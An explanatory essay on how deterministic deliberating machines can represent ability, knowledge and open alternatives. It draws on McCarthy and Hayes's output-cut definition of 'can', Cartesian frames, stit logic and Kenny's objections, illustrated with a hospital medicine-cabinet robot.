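# Ability, Knowledge, Reasons and Free Choice in Deliberating Machines

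## What a deliberating machine has to represent

A deliberating machine decides what to do by representing several actions, comparing what each would bring about, and acting on the comparison. Chess programs and some scheduling software work this way. People who build such machines soon face questions that philosophers were arguing about long before there were computers: what it is to be able to do something, how knowing a fact differs from knowing how to do something, what counts as a reason, what "if I did this" means, and whether a choice can be free if earlier events already settled it.

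*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes (1969), brought these questions together into artificial intelligence. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that would choose its actions by logic. It would look for a strategy, prove in a formal language that the strategy reaches the goal, and then carry it out. They argue that anyone who sets out to build such a program takes on a list of philosophical commitments, including one about free will. People often decide by evaluating the results of the different actions they can do. An intelligent program has to do the same, using an exact formal definition of "can", and it has to show that several actions are open to it "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

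A program that lists only the action it will in fact take correctly represents itself as deterministic, but it has nothing to compare. If it also lists other actions, it can compare them, but it now seems to hold false beliefs about itself. McCarthy and Hayes also rule out a vague solution, because they reject any theory of knowledge that no program could be built to follow, even in principle.

### The cabinet robot

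Our example, the cabinet robot, is standing at a locked medicine cabinet on a hospital ward. The cabinet opens with a three-digit code, so there are 1,000 possibilities, and the right one is 417. After three wrong entries, the keypad locks permanently. A nurse has asked the robot for a drug that is inside, but a standing rule forbids the robot to open the cabinet without authorisation. The robot is deterministic, so if it starts twice from the same state and receives the same inputs, it does the same thing both times.

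Several actions look open to the robot. It could enter 417, guess another number, ask the nurse whether she has authorisation, or do nothing. Suppose it will in fact ask the nurse. Then it was never going to take any of the other actions on this occasion.

### Determinism, automata and possible worlds

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes it from predictability and fatalism, which are easily confused with it. Nobody inside the world may be able to predict a deterministic system, because tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones later. Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. If the patient were fated to get the drug, it would arrive whatever the robot did at the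 keypad. Determinism does not imply this. If the drug arrives, it arrives partly because of what the robot did, and the robot did that because of what it computed.

Whether our own world is deterministic remains an open question in physics. McCarthy and Hayes set it aside, on the ground that modern physics is irrelevant both to common-sense decisions and to the free will problem. They work instead with automata. An automaton is a system whose present state, together with the signals it receives, fixes its next state. Time runs in whole steps. If a(t) is the automaton's state at time t and s(t) is the signal reaching it, then

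a(t + 1) = A(a(t), s(t)),

where A is a fixed rule. The signal comes from some other automaton b and depends only on the state of b at that moment: s(t) = S(b(t)). The robot could be one automaton in such a system, with the keypad and the nurse as two others. Once someone specifies all the starting states and any inputs from outside, the equations leave nothing open. Automata are "as deterministic as you can get", McCarthy (2000) remarks in a later paper on free will for robots, and that is why he uses them to illustrate it.

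The robot could not use a system of automata as its own view of the world. An automaton that represented one person's knowledge might need 2 to the power 10^10 states, and nobody knows another person well enough to list that person's inner states. McCarthy and Hayes distinguish three kinds of adequacy that a representation can have, and two of them matter here. A representation is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts that interest us. It is epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. Systems of automata are metaphysically adequate but not epistemologically adequate. A theorist can use them to say what "can" means, but the robot also needs a language for recording facts such as that the nurse is at the door and the cabinet is shut.

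A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and ours is one of them. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*, "possibly P" is true if P is true in at least one possible world, and "necessarily P" is true if P is true in all of them. There are surely possible worlds in which the robot enters 417, since the idea involves no contradiction. But if determinism is true, none of those worlds has both the same past and the same laws as ours. So whether the robot "can" enter 417 depends on which worlds count, and much of the free will debate is about which ones should.

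### Compatibilists and incompatibilists

Compatibilism is the view that an agent can have free will even if determinism is true. Incompatibilism denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two short arguments for incompatibilism. One starts from the perspective of someone deliberating, to whom the future looks like a garden of forking paths leading from a single past. On this picture, acting freely means taking one path when another was open. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, so nobody could have done otherwise and nobody acts freely.

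The other argument is that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its actions, but under determinism, conditions sufficient for those actions were in place before the agent existed. This argument doesn't depend on the agent lacking alternatives. The cabinet robot is a clear example, since those conditions include a design that somebody wrote down.

Some compatibilists hold that an agent in a deterministic world can still do otherwise, in the sense of "can" that freedom requires. Others deny that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise. Few compatibilists claim that a determined agent is the ultimate source of its actions; they usually reply that freedom does not require this. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. About 19% favoured libertarianism, here the view that people have free will and that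 determinism is therefore false, and 11% favoured the view that there is no free will.

### Comparing actions that will not happen

*Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (Kapitan 1986) defines deliberation as practical reasoning with a view to choosing some course of action. The deliberator takes two or more courses to be open. (In what follows, an option is an action that the agent represents as open to it while it deliberates.) Several philosophers, including Richard Taylor, concluded that a deliberator must therefore believe that nothing has yet determined the choice. If they are right, a determinist who deliberates is inconsistent, and a robot with correct beliefs about its own construction could not deliberate without contradicting itself.

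Kapitan thinks this reads too much into the presumption. He imagines a hiker at a fork in a path who tells a companion that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, that he cannot yet tell which it will be, and that he is unaware of anything that will cause him to choose one of them. Being unaware of a cause is much weaker than believing that there is none. Kapitan defines P as contingent relative to a set of conditions S if neither P nor its negation is a consequence of S. So the hiker's turning left may be contingent relative to the few facts he has in mind and yet settled relative to the complete state of the world.

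McCarthy and Hayes had made a similar point about programs. A program that decides by reasoning "has not computed" in advance what it will do, and so it may reasonably suppose that it can achieve whatever some sequence of its outputs would achieve. (Their formal definition of "can" replaces the program's output by an input that one can set freely.)

In 2009 the researcher Anna Salamon gave this kind of program a name and a bare definition. A could/would/should algorithm has

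- a list of alternatives a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, which it labels as actions it "could" take;
- for each alternative aᵢ an expected payoff U(aᵢ), which it labels as what "would" result;
- a step that searches the payoffs and triggers the action with the highest one.

A thermostat registers the temperature and closes a switch if the room is too cold. That is enough to keep a room warm, but nothing inside the device represents the action it does not take. McCarthy draws a similar distinction between an ordinary chess program and an automobile. The chess program generates the legal moves, tries each in turn, scores the result and plays the move with the highest score. McCarthy ascribes a little free will to the program because it considers alternatives, and none to the automobile. He later developed this idea in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002).

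With the code in memory, the cabinet robot might score asking the nurse at 8, entering 417 at 5, doing nothing at 0 and guessing at −20. It asks the nurse. It is then unclear what the 5 measured. Given its program and inputs, the robot was not going to enter 417, and in a deterministic world it could not have done so without a different past or different laws. Salamon's puzzle is that a deterministic agent will take only one of its options, so each of the other payoffs seems to be the value of an impossible event. An agent that asked too literally what would happen if it entered 417 might conclude that the laws of physics would have been broken.

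In a deterministic machine, the benefit of comparing options cannot come from choosing the best of several futures that are really available, because only one is. The definition of a could/would/should algorithm does not explain the benefit either, because it puts no constraint on the labels. If the robot's list included "walk through the cabinet door" with a payoff of 100, the algorithm would be useless but would still meet the definition. Good labels must have some property that bad ones lack, and the definition does not specify it.

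Gary Drescher's (2009) talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* answers part of the puzzle. Drescher imagines an agent in a simulated world where the program fixes every event from the start. The agent stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that one move would get it the fruit and the other would send it over the edge, so it goes for the fruit. Its reasoning about going over the cliff ensures that it never does. For Drescher, choice is a kind of computation, and objecting that no choice really occurs because the outcome was already determined is like objecting that nobody really adds up a column of figures because the sum was already determined.

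That seems right, and it answers the worry that deliberation is pointless in a deterministic world. But it does not explain why "if I moved that way, I would fall" is the correct thing for the agent to compute. Drescher concedes that a fully convincing case would need a theory of the "would be if" relation, which the talk does not provide.

### What the builder has to supply

McCarthy and Hayes list some questions that an intelligent program should be able to answer from its model of the world, such as what will happen if it takes a certain action, and whether it can figure out how to do something or must get information from elsewhere. In the cabinet example, the machine must represent five things to answer questions like these.

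1. Ability. The robot's arm can press any three keys, and 4, 1, 7 are three keys, so in one sense it can open the cabinet whatever it knows. In another sense it cannot if it has no idea of the code. The builder has to say which sense the list of options should use.
2. Knowledge. That the cabinet has a code is one fact, and what the code is is another. The robot also has to represent its own ignorance, or it will never see the point of asking anyone.
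3. Reasons. The nurse's request counts in favour of opening the cabinet and the standing rule counts against it. A single payoff figure blurs the two. McCarthy suspected that an overall evaluation function might be too difficult to design in any case, and in a letter to his colleague Don Perlis, McCarthy's *Free will and determinism* (1984), he suggested that robots might pursue several goals in parallel and decide among them only when they clash.
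4. Conditionals. To see that guessing is a bad idea, the robot must work out what would follow from a third wrong entry, including when it is never going to make one.
5. Self-knowledge. A program can have far better access to itself than a person has. McCarthy and Hayes point out that it could inspect the whole of its memory, its own code included, and even simulate (slowly) what it would do. But a robot that found out in this way that it was going to ask the nurse would no longer be ignorant of its choice, and that ignorance was what made it reasonable to treat the other actions as open.

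### Deliberating well and choosing freely

An engineer can use tests and logs to check whether the finished robot deliberates well, for example whether it considered asking for authorisation or noticed that the keypad might lock. A philosopher may ask whether its choice was free. The logs will not settle much about that, since a compatibilist and an incompatibilist could agree about every line in them and still disagree about whether the robot chose freely.

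McCarthy deliberately separated the problem of "can" from questions of praise and blame. He wrote to Perlis that philosophers dwell on "could have" rather than "can" because they want to know when praise and blame are appropriate, and that one can work on "can" without addressing that question. A robot mostly needs to reason about what it can do next, and what it could have done matters mainly for learning from mistakes. In his 2000 paper, McCarthy calls his objectives "primarily technological" and leaves out credit and blame. He distinguishes having choices from whatever freedom some people hope to get from quantum mechanics, and his example is East Germany, which denied its citizens the former but not the latter.

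The same paper states that "AI depends on a compatibilist view", which seems stronger than the engineering requires. An incompatibilist could build the cabinet robot, agree that it picks sensible actions, and still deny that it picks them freely. The builder needs only the more modest claim that a deterministic machine can usefully represent actions it will not take. But the engineering question and the question of free will are not fully separate, because both use the word "can". If incompatibilists are right that a determined agent can never do otherwise in any sense worth having, the robot's list of options is useful but false. McCarthy (1996), in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, observes that many philosophical problems take new forms when one thinks about how to design a robot. Here the problem becomes whether anybody can write down a sense of "can" that makes the robot's list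 true.

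## Defining what the agent can do

The cabinet robot is going to ask the nurse, but its list of options is true only if it can also enter 417. McCarthy and Hayes allow for this by interpreting "can" as a claim about a slightly altered system in which the robot's program no longer determines the robot's output.

### Cutting the output lines

Let S be a system of interacting automata with no outside inputs, and let p be one of the automata. We disconnect all of p's output lines and let someone outside the system send any signals on them. Replacing an agent's output with a free input in this way is called a cut. The altered system, Sᵖ, has the same states as S, and all the other automata follow their old rules. Let π be a condition on the state, such as "the cabinet is open", and let s be the present situation. Then can(p, π, s) holds if some sequence of signals on the freed lines would eventually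 take Sᵖ from s to a state that satisfies π.

McCarthy and Hayes illustrate the definition with three automata. The states a₁, a₂, a₃ and the signals s₁, s₂, s₃ are natural numbers, and the rules are:

- a₁(t + 1) = a₁(t) + s₂(t)
- a₂(t + 1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t)
- a₃(t + 1) = 0 if a₃(t) = 0, otherwise a₃(t) + 1
- s₁(t) = 2 if a₁(t) = 0, otherwise 1
- s₂(t) = 1
- s₃(t) = 0 if a₃(t) = 0, otherwise 1

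All three automata start in state 0. The system then runs like this:

| Time | a₁ | a₃ | s₁ | s₃ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Automaton 2 jumps from 0 to 2 and then climbs by one at every step. It skips state 1 and can't move down to it later because no signal is negative.

If we cut the output of automaton 1 and put a 1 on the free line at time 0, then a₂(1) = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1. It won't, because its rule makes it send a 2 when it is in state 0. McCarthy (2000) uses his four-year-old daughter's phrase "I can, but I won't" as a motto for this combination.

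If the builder cuts automaton 3 instead, automaton 1 is intact and sends its 2 at time 0, so a₂(1) = 2 + 2s₃(0). This is 2 if the free line carries a 0 and 4 if it carries a 1. Either way, automaton 2 has already passed state 1, so automaton 3 cannot put it there. But if the line could carry −1, automaton 3 could hold automaton 2 at 0 for one step, and the 1 that automaton 1 sends next would take it to state 1. So the builder has to specify which signals the free line can carry, as well as where to cut.

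A program running in S can use facts about Sᵖ to choose what to do. Suppose the robot works out what each sequence of signals would lead to in Sᵖ, then sends one of those sequences. As long as its program affects the rest of the world only through the cut lines, S will run exactly as Sᵖ would have run, so the result the robot computed for that option will come true, whichever option it picks. Salamon's "could" and "would" labels needed a property like this. "Walk through the cabinet door" lacks it, because no signals to the motors have that result.

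The cut therefore makes the robot's list true in an exact sense that is useful for deciding. This may not be the sense that an incompatibilist thinks freedom requires.

### Fixed sequences and strategies

The definition so far assumes a closed system. For systems that also receive signals from outside, McCarthy and Hayes see two ways to extend it, can_a and can_b. Under can_a, one fixed sequence of outputs must achieve the goal whatever signals arrive from outside. Under can_b, p's outputs may follow a strategy that depends on its inputs, so p can achieve the goal if some other automaton in its place would achieve it whatever signals arrive.

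Suppose the cabinet has a side compartment with two buttons. Each morning the hospital's central computer, which lies outside the system, makes one button live and lights a lamp above it. Pressing the live button opens the compartment, and pressing the other locks it for the day. A fixed output such as "press left" fails whenever the other button is live, so the robot cannot open the compartment in the sense of can_a. But the strategy "press the button under the lamp" works every morning, so the robot can open it in the sense of can_b.

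If the lamp burns out, the robot loses this ability too. On any given morning, one of the two presses would still work, but no strategy that uses only the robot's inputs can pick it out. Anything an agent can do by a fixed sequence, it can also do by a strategy that ignores its inputs.

In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes did not know which version to prefer. By 2000 McCarthy thought both were likely to be useful, which seems right. A robot that observes the results of its actions should define what it can do in terms of strategies, while one that must send its whole plan in advance needs fixed sequences. But neither version solves the problem with the main keypad. The code is part of the keypad's state rather than an outside input, so 4, 1, 7 is a fixed sequence that opens the cabinet. Under both versions, the robot "can" open it even if nobody has told it the code.

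### Where to cut

A person has no single output line, so the abilities McCarthy and Hayes attribute to him depend on where they make the cut. If they cut at the joints, any sequence of joint movements counts as available. This cut is right for asking whether a person can fit through a hole, but it also implies that he can run at top speed for an hour or jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would achieve either.

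If we draw the agent's boundary further in, where nerve impulses reach the muscles, the muscles and their limits become part of the surrounding system. The man can no longer jump over a building, but he can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never tried, because some pattern of nerve signals would keep him upright.

McCarthy and Hayes also draw the agent's boundary further in still, around an imagined "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the main part of the brain, which holds the person's knowledge of particular facts and tries to carry the decisions out. On this division, the person cannot dial the President's secret telephone number because he does not know it. If someone reads out the digits and asks whether he can dial them, the answer is yes.

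The same cuts applied to the cabinet robot give the following.

| Place of the cut | What the robot can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Joints of the arm | Enter any code; tear off the door, however weak its motors | Reach the drug through the keyhole |
| Commands to the motors | Enter any code; pick the lock, if some pattern of commands would do it | Tear off the door with weak motors |
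| Decisions leaving the planning program | Enter 4, 1, 7 when the decision names those digits | Carry out "enter the cabinet's code" if the code is not in memory |

The last row shows a difficulty with the definition. If the planning program can issue "enter 4, 1, 7", then some signal across the cut opens the cabinet, and under the definition the robot can open it with no code in memory. To reach the conclusion McCarthy and Hayes want about the President's telephone, one must either restrict the signals to decisions like "dial the President's number" or judge ability relative to a description of the action. The cut alone does neither, and they introduce separate machinery for knowledge.

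No cut captures McCarthy and Hayes's own counterexample, "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". The robot's "I can't open it, she isn't authorised" is the same sort of sentence. It concerns reasons, and under every cut in the table, the robot can still open the cabinet against the rule.

One could keep narrowing the sense of "can" until a person can do only what he actually does, but that last sense would be superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes advise against looking for a single best sense. Speakers use all of them, sometimes two in one sentence. In his letter to Perlis, *Free will and determinism*, McCarthy kept the definition but conceded that the 1969 paper was open to "carping" because it did not make clear how many different systems of automata the various uses of "can" require.

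McCarthy and Hayes list three further senses in which a program can achieve π. In the weakest, some subprogram would achieve π if it were in memory and running, whether or not the program has information that the subprogram exists. A stronger sense also requires that information in memory imply that the subprogram would work, by a proof the program is able to check. In the strongest, the program's ordinary problem-solving procedure would find the subprogram if π became a subgoal.

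The organ of will is the least definite of these places to cut. McCarthy grants that nobody can define it precisely and that it presumably matches no particular part of the brain, but he thinks it may be useful as an approximate concept. A robot's designer can often place the cut more precisely, since many robots have an actual interface between the planner and the motor controller.

### Position and make-up

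McCarthy and Hayes conclude from the definition that what an agent can do depends on its place in the system, not on the agent itself. McCarthy repeats this among his conclusions in 2000.

In the example of the three automata, automaton 2 goes to state 1 if we replace automaton 1 with a device that always sends a 1. If we instead use a broken device that sends a 2 forever, automaton 2 never reaches state 1, yet the broken device "can" put it there, exactly as the original could. The claim is true by construction, because the rule inside p no longer affects the signals on the lines in Sᵖ, so swapping one rule for another changes nothing.

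The rule that p's abilities depend on its connections to the rest of the system, and not on its internal workings, has an exception that McCarthy and Hayes do not mention. They allow π to be any condition on the state of the system, including p's own state. For example, whether the robot can make itself remember the nurse's name depends on how its memory works, regardless of where its output goes.

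The claim that ability depends on position is also less startling than it sounds, because the position of the cut determines what counts as the agent's make-up. Weak muscles don't affect what the agent can do if the cut is at the joints, but they do if it is at the nerves, because the muscles are then part of the agent's surroundings. McCarthy wants robots to be able to represent facts like "If I haven't studied calculus, I will be unable to take differential equations." That fact concerns what is in the speaker's head, so it counts as a limit on ability only if the cut is further in than the memory. Ability therefore depends on everything outside the cut, which may include most of the agent.

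### The two Martians

All this assumes a given division of the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes raise this objection themselves, using an example in which two Martians watch a meeting. One describes it as several people interacting, while the other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. The Martians will disagree about what can do what, and about what would have happened if some part had acted differently, because a part in one description may have no counterpart in the other.

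The first Martian can reply that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads. When the meeting ends, the heads stop interacting with one another but keep interacting with their bodies.

McCarthy and Hayes give this reply a mathematical form. An automaton A with k states and no inputs can be divided by writing its states into different cells of a table with m rows and n columns, where mn ≥ k. Every way of doing so turns A into two interacting automata: B, whose states are the rows, and C, whose states are the columns. At first each must signal its complete state to the other. But if two of B's signals always have the same effect on C, one can merge them, and likewise for C's signals to B. A division is good if few distinct signals remain.

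They judged the count "not worth working out in detail", but one case is easy. In this case, A has 10,000 states, and the question is whether it divides into two automata of 100 states each, with two signals in each direction.

- Each half needs a next state for 100 states times 2 incoming signals, which gives 100²⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rules. It also needs a choice of which signal to send in each state, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. That makes roughly 10⁸⁶⁰ pairs.
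- There are 10,000 to the power 10,000 rules for a single automaton with 10,000 states. Dividing by the 10,000! ways of renaming the states leaves at least 10⁴³⁴⁰ automata that really differ.

So fewer than one automaton in 10³⁴⁸⁰ divides this neatly. McCarthy and Hayes infer that an automaton with one good division will very rarely have a second. They conclude that our usual division of the world into people and things almost certainly has "a unique, objective and usually preferred status", and that the associated notion of "can" shares that status.

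The count shows that few automata divide neatly, but the inference also needs those that divide neatly in one way to seldom do so in another, which the count does not show. If the robot, the nurse and the keypad exchange few signals, for example, there are three good ways to divide them in two, depending on which one stands alone. The argument works against the second Martian's division, which runs through every neck in the room. But it gives no way to choose between cutting at the joints, at the nerves or at the will, since the traffic may be modest at all of these places. It also treats every possible automaton as equally likely, and there is no obvious reason to think the actual laws of nature were drawn at random.

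*Locality from the Spectrum* (2017) addresses a similar question in quantum physics. A Hamiltonian is the operator that determines how a quantum system changes over time, and it is local if each of its terms involves only a few subsystems. The paper presents evidence that a typical Hamiltonian that is local under one division into subsystems is not local under any other. This makes the uniqueness claim more believable for the smallest parts of a system, but it doesn't settle which collections of those parts are agents.

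McCarthy later qualified this account slightly. The cut requires that one component of the world can change while the others stay the same. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, observes that this structure usually exists only in approximate models of the world. He adds that the 1969 paper failed to note that sentences with "can" may not translate into single assertions about the world. On this later view, "the robot can enter 417" is definitely true or false within a model of robots and keypads, and we accept it as true because the model is a good one.

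### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines what an agent can do relative to a chosen division of the world into agent and environment. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·). A contains the acts the agent can choose from, E contains the ways its environment might be, and a · e is the world that results if the agent picks a while the environment is e. Each frame is one such division, and there can be many frames over the same W.

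A small frame is just a table. With "open" and "shut" as the only worlds, the side compartment looks like this while the lamp is out:

| | Left button live | Right button live |
|---|---|---|
| **Press left** | open | shut |
| **Press right** | shut | open |

In *Cartesian Frames*, the slides of an earlier talk, Garrabrant (2020) says that an agent can ensure a set of worlds S if there is an act a such that a · e is in S for every e, which means that some row lies wholly inside S. The agent can prevent S if some row lies wholly outside it, and it controls S if it can both ensure and prevent it. Neither row of this table is all "open" or all "shut", so the robot can neither ensure that the compartment opens nor prevent it from opening.

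When the lamp works, the robot gains two rows. "Press the lit button" opens the compartment in both columns and "press the unlit button" leaves it shut in both, so the robot now controls whether the compartment opens. Ensuring is can_a if the rows are fixed sequences and can_b if they are strategies. McCarthy and Hayes's closed system has only one column, and the question is whether any entry in it satisfies π.

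Ensuring is a demanding standard. If we add a column for a power failure, in which the compartment stays shut whatever the robot does, the robot can no longer ensure that it opens. In Garrabrant's example, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and one of the columns is a meteor strike before the agent's birth. Every row then contains the meteor world, so the agent controls nothing. People still say "I can take an umbrella" despite the possibility of meteors, so a builder who wants this everyday sense of "can" must leave some columns out. The 2021 paper defines an operation for this, called assuming.

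The framework can also be used to calculate what happens when the cut between agent and environment moves. Let x be the planning program's decision, y the arm's behaviour and z the state of the ward, and let all three together determine the outcome. If the agent is the whole robot, each row is a pair (x, y) and each column is a z. Externalising the arm makes it part of the environment, so each row becomes an x and each column a pair (y, z). If the program alone can ensure something, then some x works for every y and z, and the whole robot can ensure it too by combining that x with any y. The converse does not always hold. Moving the cut inwards therefore never adds an ability, even if one then deletes the columns in which the arm misbehaves.

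In this framework, an agent observes S if, for any two of its acts, it has an act that matches the first when S holds and the second when it does not. Garrabrant proves that no agent both observes and controls the same S, provided there is at least one environment. If the agent observes S, every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. If it controls S, one row lies wholly inside S and another wholly outside it, so every column contains outcomes of both kinds. The robot can therefore base its choice on the lamp only if its choice doesn't affect which lamp is lit.

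The most basic assumption Garrabrant and colleagues make is that the agent can freely choose among its acts, so Cartesian frames do not explain how a deterministic agent comes to have several rows. The cut provides one explanation, since each sequence of signals on the freed lines is a row.

### Finding the boundary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the Martian objection from what an agent can do to whether something is an agent at all. They argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, made up of a boundary, a choice of causal variables, a principle for deciding what counts as a goal, and a standard for what counts as adapting. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a stick in someone's hand, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. In another example, from the computer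 scientist Nan Jiang, a learning program runs on a neural network. The boundary could go around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers, and the agent's best policy can differ between the two. A robot built this way may have no obvious boundary between deciding and doing.

Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Their examples show that most agents have several plausible boundaries, but McCarthy and Hayes could agree and still insist that nearly all other boundaries are bad. Abel and colleagues also suggest that one might select frames by how well they predict or explain, which would make the choice much less arbitrary.

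*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) treats the search for a boundary as an optimisation problem. The environment may influence the inside only through the boundary. If the boundary lets in fluctuations that don't help the system predict or control anything, the system has to use energy to process and erase them. This approach is similar to keeping the number of signals small.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) gives less reason to expect a unique boundary around an agent. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a thing from the outside, so that each affects the other only through the blanket. Many interesting things replace their material and have moving boundaries, and allowing for this enormously increases the number of blankets in a system. To narrow them down, the paper's method statistically favours blankets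 whose behaviour is simple to describe. This preference may well pick out robots and nurses, but it comes from the modeller.

Even with a perfect boundary, the cut definition would ascribe abilities very freely. A wall clock has an output line, and some signal on that line would wake the ward, so by this definition the clock "can" wake the ward. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) warns against this kind of mistake, where a fixed schedule is taken for a choice because somebody has modelled it as an action. It measures control by how much difference the feasible sequences of actions make to what happens outside, and a system with only one feasible action scores zero. The problem doesn't arise for a robot that cuts only its own lines. But an observer who wants to know which things on the ward have options needs more than the cut, because one can cut the output of anything.

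## Testing the definition of ability on hard cases

The cut wrongly implies that a wall clock has the ability to wake a hospital ward, so a builder has reason to check it for other errors. Since the 1970s, philosophers and linguists have collected cases that any account of "can" should handle, many of them about unskilled darts players. They were mostly studying what the English word means, but their cases can also be used to test a formal definition.

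### Kenny's objections to plain possibility

The simplest way to formalize "can" is with the possibility operator of modal logic. The formula ◇p ("possibly p") is true at a world w if p is true at some world accessible from w. For ability, the accessible worlds are those that share certain facts with w, such as the strength of the robot's arm and the layout of the keypad. "The robot can enter 417" then means that these facts are compatible with its entering 417.

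In the 1970s the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that ability does not work like this. Mandelkern (2024), in *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges*, sets out which axioms Kenny's examples count against. One is T, p → ◇p, which here means that people can do whatever they actually do. But a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Kenny could never remember how to spell "seize", and guessed right half the time. He allowed that one success can be enough to show ability if the task is too hard to do by luck, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls.

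Kenny's other main example uses a pack of cards. He can pick out a card that is red or black on request, but he can't pick out a red one on request, or a black one. So ◇(p ∨ q) is true and ◇p ∨ ◇q is false. The same is true of the cabinet robot at the side compartment when the lamp has burnt out. It can press a button that is either live or dead, but it can't press the live one on request, or the dead one.

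The card example is a stronger objection than the darts example. The darts example counts against T, which holds only if every world is accessible from itself. Kenny also rejects the axiom 4, ◇◇p → ◇p, because someone who can learn German cannot yet speak it. A logician can answer both objections by dropping the conditions on accessibility behind these axioms. But the card example counts against the principle that ◇(p ∨ q) implies ◇p ∨ ◇q, which holds whichever worlds are accessible, because if p ∨ q is true at a world, then p or q is true at that same world. So anyone who accepts the card example has to give up reading "can" as truth at some accessible world.

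In a closed system, McCarthy and Hayes's definition satisfies all three principles. The robot "can" bring about anything that will happen anyway, including the start of the night shift, by sending the signals it is going to send. If a sequence of signals presses a button that is either live or dead, it presses a live one or it presses a dead one. Axiom 4 is less of a problem because a planner needs it. The plan "ask for the code, then enter it" works by first acquiring an ability. The axiom misleads only when there is a deadline, as there is for someone applying for a job in a German department.

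### Actions that guarantee the result

Brown's *On the logic of ability* (1988) keeps possible worlds but groups them into clusters. "X can bring it about that A" is true at a world if A is true at every world in some relevant cluster. We can think of a cluster as all the outcomes an action leaves open. The cluster for a hopeless player's throw contains many misses, so a lucky hit doesn't show ability. The cluster for drawing a card contains both red and black draws, so "red or black" is true at every world in it, but neither "red" nor "black" is. Ensuring a result in a Cartesian frame follows the same pattern.

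"Seeing to it that" logic, or stit logic, which Nuel Belnap, John Horty and others developed, gives the clusters a definite source. Time is a tree that branches towards the future, and a history is one complete path through it. At each moment, the agent's available choices divide the histories that pass through that moment into separate groups. An agent sees to it that A if A holds on every history in the group it chooses, and it can see to it that A if some available group has this property. Boylan, in *Abilities and Success*, treats the accounts of Brown, Horty and Belnap as equivalent and writes them as one clause, where A(w) is the set of actions available at w:

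S can φ at w if and only if there is some p in A(w) such that S φ's at every world in p.

Stit logic's tree of histories is a problem for a deterministic robot. If determinism is true, only one history passes through each moment, so the robot has one choice and can do only what it does. To use stit logic, the builder must let the branches stand for something other than futures that could really happen, such as the different outputs one could send down a cut line.

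Coalition logic applies the same pattern to groups. A group can bring about A if its members have a joint action that results in A whatever everyone else does. Suppose a controlled-drugs drawer opens only if someone turns a key while someone else enters a code. If the nurse has the key and the robot has the code, neither alone can guarantee that the drawer opens, but together they can.

All these accounts have trouble with "can't". If "can" means that some action guarantees the result, "can't" means only that no action does, so the result could still happen by luck. It should then be fine to say "she can't hit the bullseye on this throw, but she will", but people hear that as a contradiction. Willer's *Two Puzzles about Ability Can* points out a related fault in Brown's account, on which "Mary cannot but hit the board" would mean that each of her actions leaves it open that she hits the board.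 It ought to mean that she will hit it whatever she does.

### What would happen if the agent tried

Under the conditional analysis, which doesn't require guarantees, S can φ if and only if S would φ if S tried to. The analysis goes back to David Hume, and G. E. Moore used a version with "chose" in 1912. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) describes how later philosophers used "choose", "want" and "intend", met counterexamples to each, and mostly settled on "try". In the usual formal version, a function f takes a world w and a proposition and returns the closest world to w where the proposition is true, which is w itself if the proposition is true there. Then S can φ at w if S φ's at f(w, S tries to φ).

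Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, test this definition on Susie, a small child who rarely even hits the dartboard but says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Nothing in the situation settles whether she would hit it if she tried, so they treat both that conditional and the claim that she can hit it as neither true nor false. This fits people's reluctance to say either that she can or that she can't. The analysis also handles the card case, because Kenny would draw a red or black card if he tried to draw one, but it does not follow that he would draw a red card if he tried for red.

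Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm found the case that did most to discredit the conditional analysis. In Lehrer's version, Larry has such a pathological aversion to red candy that he cannot even try to take a piece from the bowl in front of him. In the closest possible world where he does try, he presumably has no aversion, so he succeeds. The analysis therefore wrongly implies that he can take a piece.

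Programmers could make a robot like Larry by adding a filter that deletes any plan containing 4, 1, 7 before the plan reaches the motor controller. The arm would enter the code if the controller received the plan, but the filter prevents that.

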